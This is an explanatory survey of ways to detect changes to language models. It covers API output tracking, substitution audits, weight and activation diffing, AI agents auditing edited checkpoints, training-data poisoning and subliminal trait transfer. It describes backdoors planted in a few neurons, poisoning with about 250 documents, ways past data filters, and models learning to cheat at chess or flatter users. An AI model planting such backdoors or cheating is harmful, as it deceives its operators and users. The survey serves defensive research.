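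With five prompts, reporting a change whenever a token is missing no longer works, because an unchanged model would trigger a report in 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%, of checks. The experiments instead measured how far the proportions had moved on each prompt and averaged the five distances. If the reference split is 50–50, three identical answers give a distance of 0.5, and a two-to-one split gives 0.17. An unchanged model gives three identical answers on all five prompts only once in 1,024 checks. A tester who reports a change after seeing identical answers on at least four prompts would have a false alarm in 1.6% of checks, but would also catch a change that left one of the ties intact.

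### TinyChange

To compare methods fairly, researchers need models that they have altered by known amounts. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* introduced TinyChange, a benchmark of such models. The variants are made from an open model by fine-tuning it for different numbers of steps, adding random noise to its weights, or removing a share of them. The fine-tuning examples are ordinary conversations with GPT-4, chosen to resemble what the models already produce so that the change is hard to notice.

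The researchers evaluated each method by its ROC AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen comparison between a model and its altered version gets a higher score than a randomly chosen comparison between the model and itself. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The first study covered 290 variants of five models.

| Method | Access needed | ROC AUC | Yearly cost of querying each prompt hourly |
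|---|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions from a standard benchmark | Text | 0.878 | $332 |
| MET | Text | 0.670 | $146 |
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |

The gap was widest for small changes. The researchers considered a method reliable if it reached an AUC of 0.9. MET reached that only when they had removed half of a model's weights, while log-probability tracking still reached it when they had removed one in 1,024.

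Fine-tuning through an adapter was hard to detect with any method. On the smallest model, one step of adapter training moved the weights about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning. This matters in practice because adapters are a common and cheap way to customise a model.

The B3IT study extended the benchmark to nine models of 0.5 to 9 billion weights and to fainter changes. Sending five prompts three times each every hour would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. At that cost, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.90, while the next best text-only method, MET at a temperature of zero, reached 0.61. Reaching 0.88 with MET would cost $67 a year. B3IT detected fine-tuning on a single example with an AUC of 0.87.

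A test with an AUC of 0.90 may still miss most changes in use. If the scores of changed and unchanged models followed bell curves of equal width, such a test would catch only about 30% of changes in a single check at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The figure of 0.90 is also an average over changes of very different sizes, some of which the test nearly always catches and others it nearly always misses. In addition, TinyChange alters only the weights of fairly small models. It does not include new system prompts or different serving setups, which often cause changes in commercial services.

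### Watching live services

Both groups of experiments also tested commercial endpoints, where the researchers could not confirm which alarms were right. In the log-probability experiments, they compared each day's 24 hourly responses with those of the next day. They reported a change only when the difference was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's recent average. This strict rule produced the 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints.

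Many of those endpoints were observed for only part of the four months. The rate over the time actually observed was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, higher than the rate calculated by assuming four full months for each. It varied a good deal by provider, with nine suspected changes in 4.1 endpoint-years at Fireworks and none in 6.9 at OpenAI.

No provider confirmed any of the changes, but the data sometimes contained a clue to the cause. On one endpoint run by the provider Chutes, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which the researchers attributed to a superficial change in the tokenizer. Two of the 37 changes affected free versions of models whose paid versions also changed, so there were probably slightly fewer than 37 separate events.

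The B3IT trial began with 93 endpoints, of which 53 had at least one border input. The researchers queried these 53 once a day for 23 days, and counted a change only if the distance stayed below a threshold for at least four days and then above it for at least four more. Eight endpoints met this condition. Together AI's public changelog explains one of the changes. According to the entry, the company redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different one with 14 billion on 29 January 2026. Two other changes were in copies of DeepSeek-V3 on other services. They came around when Together AI replaced that model with a newer version, and *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* suggests that the other services may have done the same.

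Eight changes in 23 days on 53 endpoints is about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the earlier study. The true rate may have been higher, because the rule could not count a change in the first or last four days. But this is weak evidence that providers had begun to make changes more often, because the numbers are small, the two studies covered different endpoints, and their thresholds are not comparable.

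Both trials were cheap. Hourly B3IT checks would have cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year, so price no longer prevents customers from monitoring the services they use, though some terms of service might still prevent it.

### The price of hourly checks

A test with a 1% false-alarm rate that runs every hour, or 8,760 times a year, will raise about 88 false alarms a year on an endpoint that never changes. At the rate of 0.86 real changes a year, only about one alarm in 100 would be genuine, even if the test missed nothing. Someone who monitored 189 endpoints this way would have about 45 false alarms to investigate every day.

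A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms. An hourly test needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.011% per check to average one false alarm a year. The five-prompt rule that requires identical answers on every prompt has a rate of about 0.1%, which would produce eight or nine false alarms a year if the test runs hourly, but only about one every three years if it runs daily.

Strict thresholds make each check more likely to miss a change, but repeated checks give more chances to catch a lasting one. If each hourly check independently had a 30% chance of catching a permanent change, the chance of detecting it within 12 hours would be about 99%. Real checks are less independent. A change that leaves all five ties intact at noon will probably leave them intact at one o'clock, and a test on a rolling 24-hour window reuses nearly all of its data from one hour to the next.

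Requiring a change to persist before raising an alarm also removes most false alarms, but it delays real ones and misses brief changes. Under the four-day rule in the B3IT trial, a customer would have learned of each change four days late. That rule might have missed OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o, which the company began to withdraw three days after finishing the rollout.

The baseline also matters. The log-probability study compared neighbouring days, which works well for a sudden switch. But if a provider moved customers to a new model gradually over several weeks, the difference between one day and the next might never be large enough to detect. B3IT compares every check with the original sample, so the difference would build up until it crossed the threshold.

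### Substitution or a legitimate setting

A comparison with past outputs cannot show that the provider was honest to begin with. A provider might have sent some requests to a cheaper model from the first day, in which case that mixture is the customer's baseline. For open-weight models, an auditor can compare the service with the model the provider claims to run. This is difficult because honest providers run the same model with their own temperatures, default system prompts, and repetition penalties.

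*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test meant to distinguish these settings from substitution. The null hypothesis is that the provider is serving the claimed model under one of a range of legitimate settings. The test is based on the expectation that a legitimate setting makes all the answers somewhat more or less typical of the model, whereas a substitute adds individual answers that the claimed model would have been unlikely to write.

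The auditor collects answers from the service and runs the claimed model over each one to see how surprising its tokens are. The score of an answer is

z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

An answer with a total surprise of 130 scores 3.75 if the model's expected total is 100 and the standard deviation is 8. The auditor next finds the temperature at which the scores of the whole batch balance out around zero, which removes most of the effect of legitimate settings, and then counts the answers that still score above 3. To set the threshold for this count, the auditor generates answers from a local copy under 16 to 19 legitimate settings and takes the highest count that any of them would normally produce. For one of the tested models, with long answers, this threshold allowed five unusual answers in 200.

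The method raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits on 26 endpoints that the researchers had classed as honest. To measure detection, they simulated cheating by mixing real answers from substitute models with answers from the claimed one. When a substitute wrote 10% of 200 answers, the audit detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. Each audit cost less than $0.16 in service charges, plus a few minutes on a GPU.

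Substitutes closely related to the original model were the hardest to detect. The worst case was the previous release of Qwen, when it was served from its developer's own platform and gave long answers. The audit detected this substitution at most 7% of the time, even when the older release wrote a quarter of the answers. Customers may well care about it, because a provider could plausibly use an older release to save money.

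The results depend heavily on which settings count as legitimate. When the range excluded repetition and presence penalties, the false-alarm rate for the Qwen developer's own endpoint rose to 26.9% on short answers. But a wider range makes it easier for a dishonest provider to pass. When Mei and colleagues calibrated MET, a rival method, to the same range of settings, it detected none of the 10% substitutions. They adapted MET themselves, so an independent comparison would be useful.

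Someone also has to decide which changes count as legitimate. In 79% of runs on short answers and 99% on long ones, the audit flagged a provider that was serving the right model but openly adds its own system prompt. API-TAIL, by contrast, is designed to treat a new repetition penalty as normal, even though it changes the product that customers approved. A customer who wants to hear about every change needs one of the more sensitive tests and has to accept alarms about routine maintenance.

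### Harmless alarms and untested inputs

All of these methods measure how much outputs differ, which is a poor guide to how much a change matters. B3IT can react to fine-tuning on a single innocuous conversation, a change no user would notice. New chips or a new version of the serving software can break a tie as easily as a malicious edit can. An alarm gives the operator a date for the change and a reason to investigate. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* recommends running a cheap test constantly and investigating suspicious cases more thoroughly.

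The tests can nevertheless detect a change without triggering its harmful effects. Fine-tuning usually alters all of a model's weights, so a backdoor added after the first sample may shift the answer to "x" even if the tester doesn't know the trigger. This is an advantage over searching directly for bad answers, where finding none in N tests rules out only rates above about 3/N. But neither TinyChange study included a planted backdoor, so how often this works is unknown. The tests would miss a backdoor that predates the first sample, as would a hash check.

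Changes outside the weights can leave responses to the test prompts unchanged. Making a model end its answers sooner may not alter the first token. A new filter for medical questions would not affect a one-letter prompt, and neither would a rule that sends only long documents to a cheaper model. A provider that recognised the monitoring requests could also keep its answers to them constant.

A small check can also miss faults that affect a small share of traffic, because few or none of its requests may be affected. A daily B3IT check makes 15 requests. If Anthropic's 2025 routing fault had affected those requests at random at its initial rate of 0.8%, only about one check in nine would have included a misrouted answer, and one odd answer in 15 would rarely move the average enough to raise an alarm. At the fault's peak rate of 16%, two or three of the 15 answers would have come from the wrong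 servers, which might still have looked like noise.

Customers can narrow these gaps by adding prompts from their own product and comparing full answers, as MET does. This raises the cost again, and the test still covers only the kinds of request the customer thought to include.

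## Comparing a model's weights and internal activity with a trusted version

An alarm from comparing outputs does not show what changed. An operator that has kept a trusted earlier checkpoint can investigate by comparing the two versions' weights, their internal activity, or the scores they give to each possible next token. Researchers call this model diffing. Most forms need the weights of both versions, so they suit developers and organisations that run downloaded copies.

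An approved update changes the hash of the weights whether or not someone also made an unapproved change. Model diffing can help tell these cases apart because it can show where the versions differ and sometimes what the difference does.

### Subtracting the weights

Two checkpoints with the same architecture have the same number of weights in the same places, so a program can subtract one from the other:

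Δ = W<sub>later</sub> − W<sub>earlier</sub>

If someone edited one weight, the difference between the model and the trusted version is zero for every other weight. Operators can therefore find the edit, but they can't tell from the difference alone how it changes the model's behavior, because that depends on billions of other weights.

Knowing which weights changed is less useful after a legitimate update, because fine-tuning and quantization can each alter nearly every weight. The operator can check a quantized model by quantizing the trusted checkpoint with the same software and comparing the hashes of the two results. Fine-tuning is much harder to repeat exactly, so the operator has to judge whether the pattern of changes looks normal.

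The overall size of the change is a poor guide. A better one is its concentration in a few neurons, the small units of a network, each with its own set of weights. If dₙ is the distance that neuron n's weights have moved, the overall size is the square root of Σdₙ². The concentration is the share of Σdₙ² that comes from the neurons that moved furthest. Here is an invented example for a layer of 12,000 neurons:

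| Update | Overall size | Share from the ten most-changed neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning moves every neuron by 10 units | 1,095 | 0.08% |
| The same, but someone also moves seven neurons by 150 units | 1,165 | 12% |
| Fine-tuning on poisoned data moves every neuron by 10 units | 1,095 | 0.08% |

The seven edited neurons increase the overall size of the weight change by only 6%, which could also result from a slightly longer training run, but they raise its concentration about 140-fold. Real fine-tuning changes some neurons more than others, so the normal share would be higher than 0.08%. The operator would have to measure that share on past updates before setting a threshold.

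The poisoned update has the same figures as the innocent one because the harmful behaviour was added through ordinary training. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) created a case like this by giving a clean language model a little extra training on poisoned examples. The two versions differed by small changes spread across all the weights, so a test for concentrated edits would probably have missed the poisoning.

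### A backdoor in fewer than ten neurons

A harmful edit can change very few of a model's weights. In *Lazarus, veni foras* (November 2026), Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft planted backdoors in three open models by altering fewer than ten neurons in each, without retraining. When a trigger appeared, the altered model produced a command chosen by the attacker, which a programming agent might then run with all its permissions. In a model with 8 billion weights, altering seven neurons made it produce the command in at least 98.8% of test cases with the trigger, and almost never without it. If each neuron has about 12,000 weights, the edit changed roughly one weight in 95,000. Another of the altered models performed much like the original on mathematics and programming benchmarks.

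Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique. An attacker would need to modify the stored weights, which they could do by altering an open model and publishing the copy, or by using write access at a developer before release.

A hash check would expose the edit in a supposedly exact copy of the original, but not in a fine-tuned or compressed version, because fine-tuning and compression also change the hash. For these versions, Zeng and colleagues recommend comparing the weights with those of the base model that the publisher names. Fine-tuning and quantization change weights across the model, whereas this kind of backdoor makes large changes to a few sets of weights.

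To force a chosen word into the output, a few neurons must outweigh everything else in the model that favours other words, so their weights can't all be small. For the most compact edits, the paper proves a minimum size for every altered neuron, which depends on how strongly the edit pushes the output. The guarantee is weaker for less compact edits.

Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, said reliable detection requires comparison with the original weights and that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe". This seems right, but the study's detection experiments tested the harder task of finding the edit without the original, so they did not measure how well that comparison works.

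### AI agents as auditors

For those experiments, Zeng and colleagues collected 114 edited checkpoints and 103 unedited ones. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 separately examined each checkpoint, with up to two hours to inspect the weights and run the model. The agents had no original to compare with and no hint about the trigger or the location of the edit. They could answer that the model was tampered with, that it was clean, or that they could not tell.

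The researchers also built a statistical detector that scores how unusual a model's neurons are. They fitted it on 151 of the checkpoints and tested it on the other 66.

| Auditor | Edited models flagged | Unedited models flagged | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 83 of 114 | 1 of 103 | 31 edited, 102 unedited |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64 of 114 | 2 of 103 | 3 edited, 5 unedited |
| Statistical detector | 32 of 35 | 3 of 31 | None |

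Astra rarely raised a false alarm, but it never classified any model as unedited, so an operator who investigated every undecided case would have had to investigate all the unedited models too. Opus 5.5 did classify models as unedited, including 47 that had been edited.

The statistical detector caught the most edited models but also raised the most false alarms. If a public repository scanned 100,000 models and one in 1,000 had such an edit, the detector would, at the measured rates, flag about 91 of the 100 edited models and about 9,700 clean ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be genuine. Astra would flag about 73 edited models and 970 clean ones, though it raised only one false alarm on 103 clean models, which is too few to estimate that rate precisely. The scan could take up to two hours per model, or 200,000 hours of agent time in total.

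The agents had no trusted copy for comparison, and an earlier trial shows how that can cause a false alarm. The researchers gave Claude Opus 5 an edited model and, in a separate session, the unedited original. Claude found all seven altered neurons in the edited model, helped by instructions that happened to name one of them as an example. In the original, it mistook a normal quirk of the network for tampering. A comparison with a trusted copy would have shown that nobody had changed the neuron involved.

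Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at Exabeam, objected that Microsoft's article on the research gave "no operational detection rates, false-positive rates, or costs". ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* also reports his warning that success on experimental edits doesn't establish reliable detection of an attacker who designs around the scanner. The paper does give laboratory rates, so his first complaint is only partly fair to the research. But those rates come from variants of just three base models, all edited with one family of techniques, and the detector's designers knew how the edits worked. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that detection still needs testing on other kinds of edit. Kirkwood's objection therefore still holds for operators who want to know how an AI auditor would perform on their own models.

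Goworek and colleagues tested whether Astra could identify a poisoned model by reading its weights as text, without running any code. In each trial, Astra received two small language models and had to choose the one that had been poisoned to write gibberish after a certain keyword. It chose correctly in all 10 trials when the poisoning continued throughout training, but in only 7 of 10 when the poisoning occurred during later fine-tuning. Guessing would match or beat that second score about 17% of the time.

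Astra also received a base model with pairs of adapters. An adapter in effect stores the changes made to the base model, so Astra could read those changes directly. In 23 of 32 trials, it picked the adapter that made the model lie or run scams over one that only changed its tone. Guessing would do that well only about 1% of the time. When the malicious adapter contained a backdoor, Astra was right in 13 of 32 trials at one reasoning setting and 17 of 32 at a higher one, which is no better than chance.

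Astra never identified a trigger or correctly described what a poisoned model did. It usually concluded that the model poisoned by fine-tuning had been trained to stop early. Astra was always told that one of the two models was poisoned, so the trials don't measure how often it would wrongly flag a clean model. Goworek and colleagues did the work in a three-day sprint, with small models and few trials, and they expect that agents with programming tools could do better.

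### Differences in internal activity

An operator who can't interpret a change in the weights can run both versions on the same text and compare their internal activity. At each layer, a model represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations. Subtracting the earlier version's activations from the later one's shows how the update changed the model's processing of that text.

Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that this shift can reveal what a model was fine-tuned on, even when the text has nothing to do with the subject. They used 10,000 samples of ordinary text and looked only at the first five tokens of each. For each position j, they averaged the difference at the model's middle layer:

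δ̄ⱼ = average of (h<sub>later, j</sub> − h<sub>earlier, j</sub>)

Here h is the list of activations. The researchers then translated the difference δ̄ⱼ into words in two ways. First, they found the tokens that the model associates with it. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, these included "stocks", "options" and "investments". Second, they steered the fine-tuned model by adding a magnified copy of δ̄ⱼ to its activations while it wrote. They raised the magnification as far as they could before the text stopped making sense.

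One model acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. When steered and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began writing about "a cozy cat coffee". Comparing activations therefore revealed an effect that someone inspecting the training data would have missed, because the data contained only numbers.

To measure how informative the differences were, Minder and colleagues gave them to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also question both versions. The agent described the purpose of the fine-tuning, and another model graded its description from 1 to 5. The test covered 33 fine-tuned models, made from seven originals with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts, six had been trained to give harmful advice, which made them misbehave more generally, six hid a secret word in a guessing game, and one was the model with a preference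 for cats. The agent was more than twice as good at identifying the broad purpose as agents that could only question the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

The agent still missed things that would matter to an operator. In one case the researchers had trained a model on false facts about baking cakes. The agent correctly reported that the training concerned technical cookery, but not that the facts were false, and it scored 3.

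The experiment also didn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm by finding something sinister in a harmless update. Every model in the test had been fine-tuned, so the grades measure only how well the agent explained a known change. None of the 33 models had a backdoor with a trigger, and such a backdoor might leave little trace on text that lacks the trigger.

These models were probably easier to read than most real updates. The researchers suspect that the traces come from overfitting, since each model's training examples all shared a theme. When they mixed unrelated text into the training data, the traces mostly disappeared. A developer's regular update covers many subjects, so a small amount of malicious data in it might be hard to detect in the average.

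### Amplifying the difference in outputs

Operators can also magnify the difference in what the two versions would write. At each step, both versions score every possible next token, and a program combines the scores:

amplified score = later + a(later − earlier)

With a = 0, this is just the later model. As a rises, the program favours tokens that the update made more likely and avoids those it made less likely. Converting the scores to probabilities shows why this helps with rare behaviour:

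p<sub>amplified</sub> ∝ p<sub>later</sub> × (p<sub>later</sub> / p<sub>earlier</sub>)ᵃ

Suppose an update raises the probability of a harmful reply's first token from 0.001% to 0.01%. A tester would need to sample the later model about 30,000 times for a 95% chance of seeing that token. With a = 3, the tenfold increase multiplies the token's weight by 10³, which raises its probability to about 9%, and 32 samples give the same 95% chance.

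Minder and colleagues note in their survey of earlier work that Aranguri and McGrath used this kind of amplification in 2025 to bring out rare, unwanted behaviour. The tester doesn't need to know what the behaviour is, but does need to choose prompts that have become somewhat more likely to trigger it.

Amplification also exaggerates harmless changes. If an update made a model slightly more formal, the amplified version may sound absurdly stiff, and at high values of a the text can become incoherent. Nobody uses the amplified model, so a tester who sees it do something alarming has to estimate how often the later version does the same thing in practice to avoid false alarms.

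The method works only if the two versions' scores differ on the test prompts. On text without the trigger, the models that Microsoft's researchers edited gave almost the same probabilities as the originals, so there would have been little difference to amplify. Amplification is better suited to finding a behaviour that has become slightly more common everywhere than one that appears only in response to a particular phrase.

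If a service returns log probabilities, a customer could in principle use the same formula while the provider still offers the old version. But such services return only short lists, which would omit the rarest tokens.

### Finding the right version to compare with

All these comparisons require the operator to know which earlier model the later one came from. The publisher's description of a model in a public repository may be missing or wrong. Cisco's Model Provenance Kit, released in April 2026, can help identify the earlier model.

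Cisco's toolkit first makes a quick comparison of the two models' architectures and examines the weights only if that doesn't settle whether the models share an origin. It compares features such as the geometry of the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token) and the normalization layers (which rescale activity between steps), then combines the evidence into a single score. According to Particle.news' *Cisco Launches Open-Source Toolkit to Verify AI Model Lineage*, the starter set contains fingerprints of about 150 base models, so an operator can search for an unknown model's likely parent.

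The same summary reports that the kit was right on 96.4% of 111 pairs of models. It missed four related pairs, in which someone had rebuilt the model drastically or trained a new one to imitate it. These results and the reported F1 score of 0.963 are consistent with the kit correctly matching 52 of 56 related pairs and falsely matching none of 55 unrelated ones. *Models Don't Have Passports* applies the kit to NVIDIA's Nemotron models, some of which NVIDIA built on Alibaba's Qwen weights and others on its own or Meta's. The paper examines whether such links remain detectable after another company trains a model further and releases it.

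A high score does not rule out tampering, since a copy with seven altered neurons would presumably still match its parent. But it does give the operator a candidate for the subtraction. If the kit traces an undocumented model to a particular Qwen release, the operator can download that release from Alibaba and look for concentrated changes.

### If the trusted version was already compromised

Suppose an intruder plants a backdoor in March, and in June the operator compares the current model with May's checkpoint. Both contain the backdoor, so subtracting one model's weights, activations or token scores from the other's largely cancels it out. The operator sees only the legitimate changes made since May and may conclude that the model is sound.

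Comparing with February's checkpoint would reveal the difference, but mixed with four months of legitimate changes instead of one. Older checkpoints are more likely to predate an attack but are harder to compare with. An operator can reduce this problem by keeping a series of checkpoints and comparing each with the next, since an edit to a few neurons should stand out in the month it occurred. Storage is a minor obstacle, because monthly copies of a model with 70 billion weights, at 140 gigabytes each, take up about 3.4 terabytes over two years. Each copy also needs a recorded hash so that the operator can tell if someone has swapped it.

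A longer series doesn't help if the developer trained on poisoned data from the start, because no clean version ever existed. Goworek and colleagues could compare a model poisoned throughout training with a clean one only because they had trained both.

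## Changes that enter through training data, memory and AI-written code

Hashes, logs and signatures cannot reveal poison that was already in the training data when the developer collected it. Operators have the same problem when an agent rewrites its own memory, or when an AI system writes part of the training code and a reviewer approves it. In each case, the operator has to examine the data, memory or code itself, or look for its effects.

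### How few poisoned documents are enough

Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek then used to train its R1 model. The text gave users a way around the model's safeguards.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. That would make large models harder to poison, because they train on more data. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training data. The documents taught the model to write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared and to behave normally otherwise.

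The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 planted documents and did not work with 100. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the model's text was, by more than 200. The researchers considered a rise of 50 enough for noticeable gibberish. For the largest model, 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data. If the attack had required 0.1% of the data, the attacker would have had to plant 260 million tokens.

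In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect on how often the backdoor worked. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests, and it did about as well on standard benchmarks as an unpoisoned model.

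These experiments do not show that 250 documents would be enough for a frontier model, which has far more than 13 billion weights. Gibberish is also a simple behaviour to teach, and the researchers did not test whether more complex behaviour, such as an agent taking harmful actions in particular settings, would need more examples. They also did not test whether a backdoor planted at the start of training survives later safety training. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne go beyond this evidence when they take it to suggest that a small number of samples can poison models of any size.

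Poisoning a model through fine-tuning can take even fewer examples. Digital Trends reported in July 2026 that Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer, had used ten poisoned examples to make an open-weight model write code that attackers could exploit. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100.

Reading a sample of the data is a weak defence against so few poisoned examples. If ten of 10,000 examples are poisoned, someone who reads 500 at random has about a 40% chance of seeing at least one. The reader must then recognise the flaw in the code.

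### What a filter has to catch

Developers use automatic filters to remove suspicious documents before training. If a filter catches a share c of the poisoned documents and an attacker needs 250 to get through, the attacker has to plant about

n = 250 / (1 − c)

Banerjee and Aarne apply this to a hypothetical model with 5 trillion weights, trained on 20 tokens per weight, or 100 trillion tokens in all. They assume each poisoned document has 1,150 tokens.

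| Share of poison caught | Documents to plant | Poisoned tokens | Share of training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 287,500 | 0.00000029% |
| 99% | 25,000 | 29 million | 0.000029% |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 287 million | 0.00029% |

Even if a filter catches 99.9% of the poison, the attacker needs to control only about three tokens in every million. Documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments averaged 1,680 tokens. Using that average would raise the token totals by almost half but leave the document counts the same.

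The calculation assumes that 250 documents would still be enough to poison a model almost 400 times larger than any in the experiments. It also assumes the filter is equally likely to catch each document. Real poisoned documents may resemble one another, so a filter that catches one could catch nearly all of them. An attacker who knew how the filter worked could write documents that it nearly always missed. Banerjee and Aarne therefore advise developers to keep their filters secret.

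To get 250 poisoned documents past a filter that catches 99.9% of them, an attacker would have to submit 250,000, which is 1,000 times as many as without the filter. An operator could then find the other 249,750 among the rejected documents. But if the average document has 1,000 tokens, the full dataset contains 100 billion documents, and a filter that wrongly rejected just 0.1% of the harmless ones would discard about 100 million. Only about one rejected document in 400 would be poisoned, so the operator would have a better chance of finding the poisoned ones by looking for groups of similar documents than by reading at random.

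### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Filters screen for suspicious content, but training data can change a model without containing any. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported this effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They told one model, the teacher, that it loved a particular animal, such as owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that was not a number and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student tended to name the teacher's. The effect appeared when both models came from the same base model, but not when, for example, the teacher was GPT-4.1 and the student was a Qwen model.

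A toy model with two weights, u and v, shows how a student model can pick up a teacher's trait from unrelated data. Both weights start at 0. The model's preference for cats is v, and the numbers it writes depend on u + v. A teacher is made from this model by raising v to 1, so its u + v is also 1. A student starts with both weights at 0 and is trained to copy the teacher's numbers, which requires u + v = 1. Ordinary training raises both weights equally, to 0.5 each. The student now has half the teacher's preference for cats, although its training data never mentioned cats.

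In a different base model, the numbers might depend on u − v. Learning the same numbers would then move v to −0.5, and the student would like cats less than before. Cloud and colleagues proved more generally that if the teacher and student start with the same weights, a small enough training step on anything the teacher writes moves the student's weights towards the teacher's.

Later experiments extended the effect from preferences to more worrying behaviour. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to answer in French if a prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise, then trained a student model on number sequences from that teacher. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names, so it had learned part of a backdoor from data that contained neither the trigger nor the behaviour.

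In another test, the teacher cheated at a computer chess game it could not win fairly. Students trained on its number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. In both tests, the students learned from the probabilities of the teacher's 32 most likely tokens at each step, which carry more information than the text alone. Dubiński and colleagues chose these behaviours as stand-ins for complex problems such as secret loyalties, but did not test those problems directly.

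### Does the teacher have to be a relative?

If subliminal learning worked only between models with the same origin, an operator could avoid it by using training data from an unrelated model, but the evidence is mixed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer through number sequences between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found a small amount of transfer between Qwen and Llama. After training on a million number sequences from a Qwen model that favored cats, a Llama model named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000. A Qwen model trained on the same sequences named cats in 57% to 80%.

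*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) varied the models' starting weights, training data, size and architecture, and found some transfer in every case, though it was usually much weaker between different models. Among small Pythia students that preferred the target animal more than every control student did, the median increase in preference was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model, but only 0.8 points when they had different starting weights and had seen their data in a different order.

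The difference largely disappeared when the student learned from all the teacher's next-token probabilities. In that setup, the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Developers often train small models on the probabilities of larger ones, so a small model's separate origin may not protect it from picking up the larger model's preferences. But most of the detailed experiments used a model with 160 million weights, and Tang and colleagues caution that larger models may behave differently.

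Other researchers doubt that the effect is robust. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that it depends on LoRA, a common way of training adapters. They found that it disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. Tang and colleagues did see transfer with full fine-tuning, though in a much smaller model.

Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depends on the system prompt. They trained a Qwen model, with its standard system prompt in place, on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher model. At the most effective adapter size, the trained model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with that prompt and 12.9% without it, compared with 8.9% before training. An operator who tested without the prompt could easily have missed the change.

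### Inspecting data that looks clean

Neither a person nor an automatic filter can reliably recognise a harmful number sequence, because no single line is harmful. Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers in a teacher's sequences with random ones, keeping how often each number appeared. In small Pythia models, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained. An operator might detect such a signal by comparing how often each number appears in the data and in a clean model's output. In the OLMo models, however, only 5% to 36% remained, so most of the signal was in the order of the numbers or their relation to the prompt.

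Ordinary prose can also carry hidden traits. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, whose poisoned examples a language model filter failed to remove even after researchers told it how the attack worked and what behaviour to look for. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* reports that the attack works across model families.

Since inspecting the text may reveal nothing, its origin matters more. Banerjee and Aarne advise developers to record which model wrote each piece of synthetic data and to be especially careful with data from the model they are training. They say subliminal learning works only between models with the same base. The newer experiments contradict this, but the advice is still sound because transfer is usually strongest between such models. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* recommends keeping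 tamper-proof records of all training data.

An operator may also be able to find a hidden trait without knowing what it is. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, use the fact that a teacher's trait affects everything it writes, while the skills a student learns vary from task to task. Their method has four steps:

1. The teacher writes several datasets for different tasks.
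2. The operator fine-tunes a fresh copy of the same base model on each dataset and records how the weights changed.
3. A program looks for a direction in which the weights moved by nearly the same amount every time.
4. The operator exaggerates the change in that direction and reads what the model writes.

For example, four datasets might move the weights by 1.1, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.9 in the direction of the trait, and by 2, 8, 4 and 6 in the direction of a useful skill. The averages are 1 for the trait and 5 for the skill, so averaging alone would mostly reveal the skill. The method divides each average by its variance, which is 0.01 for the trait and 5 for the skill. This gives 100 for the trait and 1 for the skill, so the trait stands out.

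In tests on a Qwen model, the method recovered hidden preferences for animals and could suppress them with almost no loss of task performance. It always returns a direction, even when there is no hidden trait, so Egan and colleagues describe it as a screening tool whose results a person has to interpret. It could miss a trait that affects some datasets much more than others.

### Memory and user feedback

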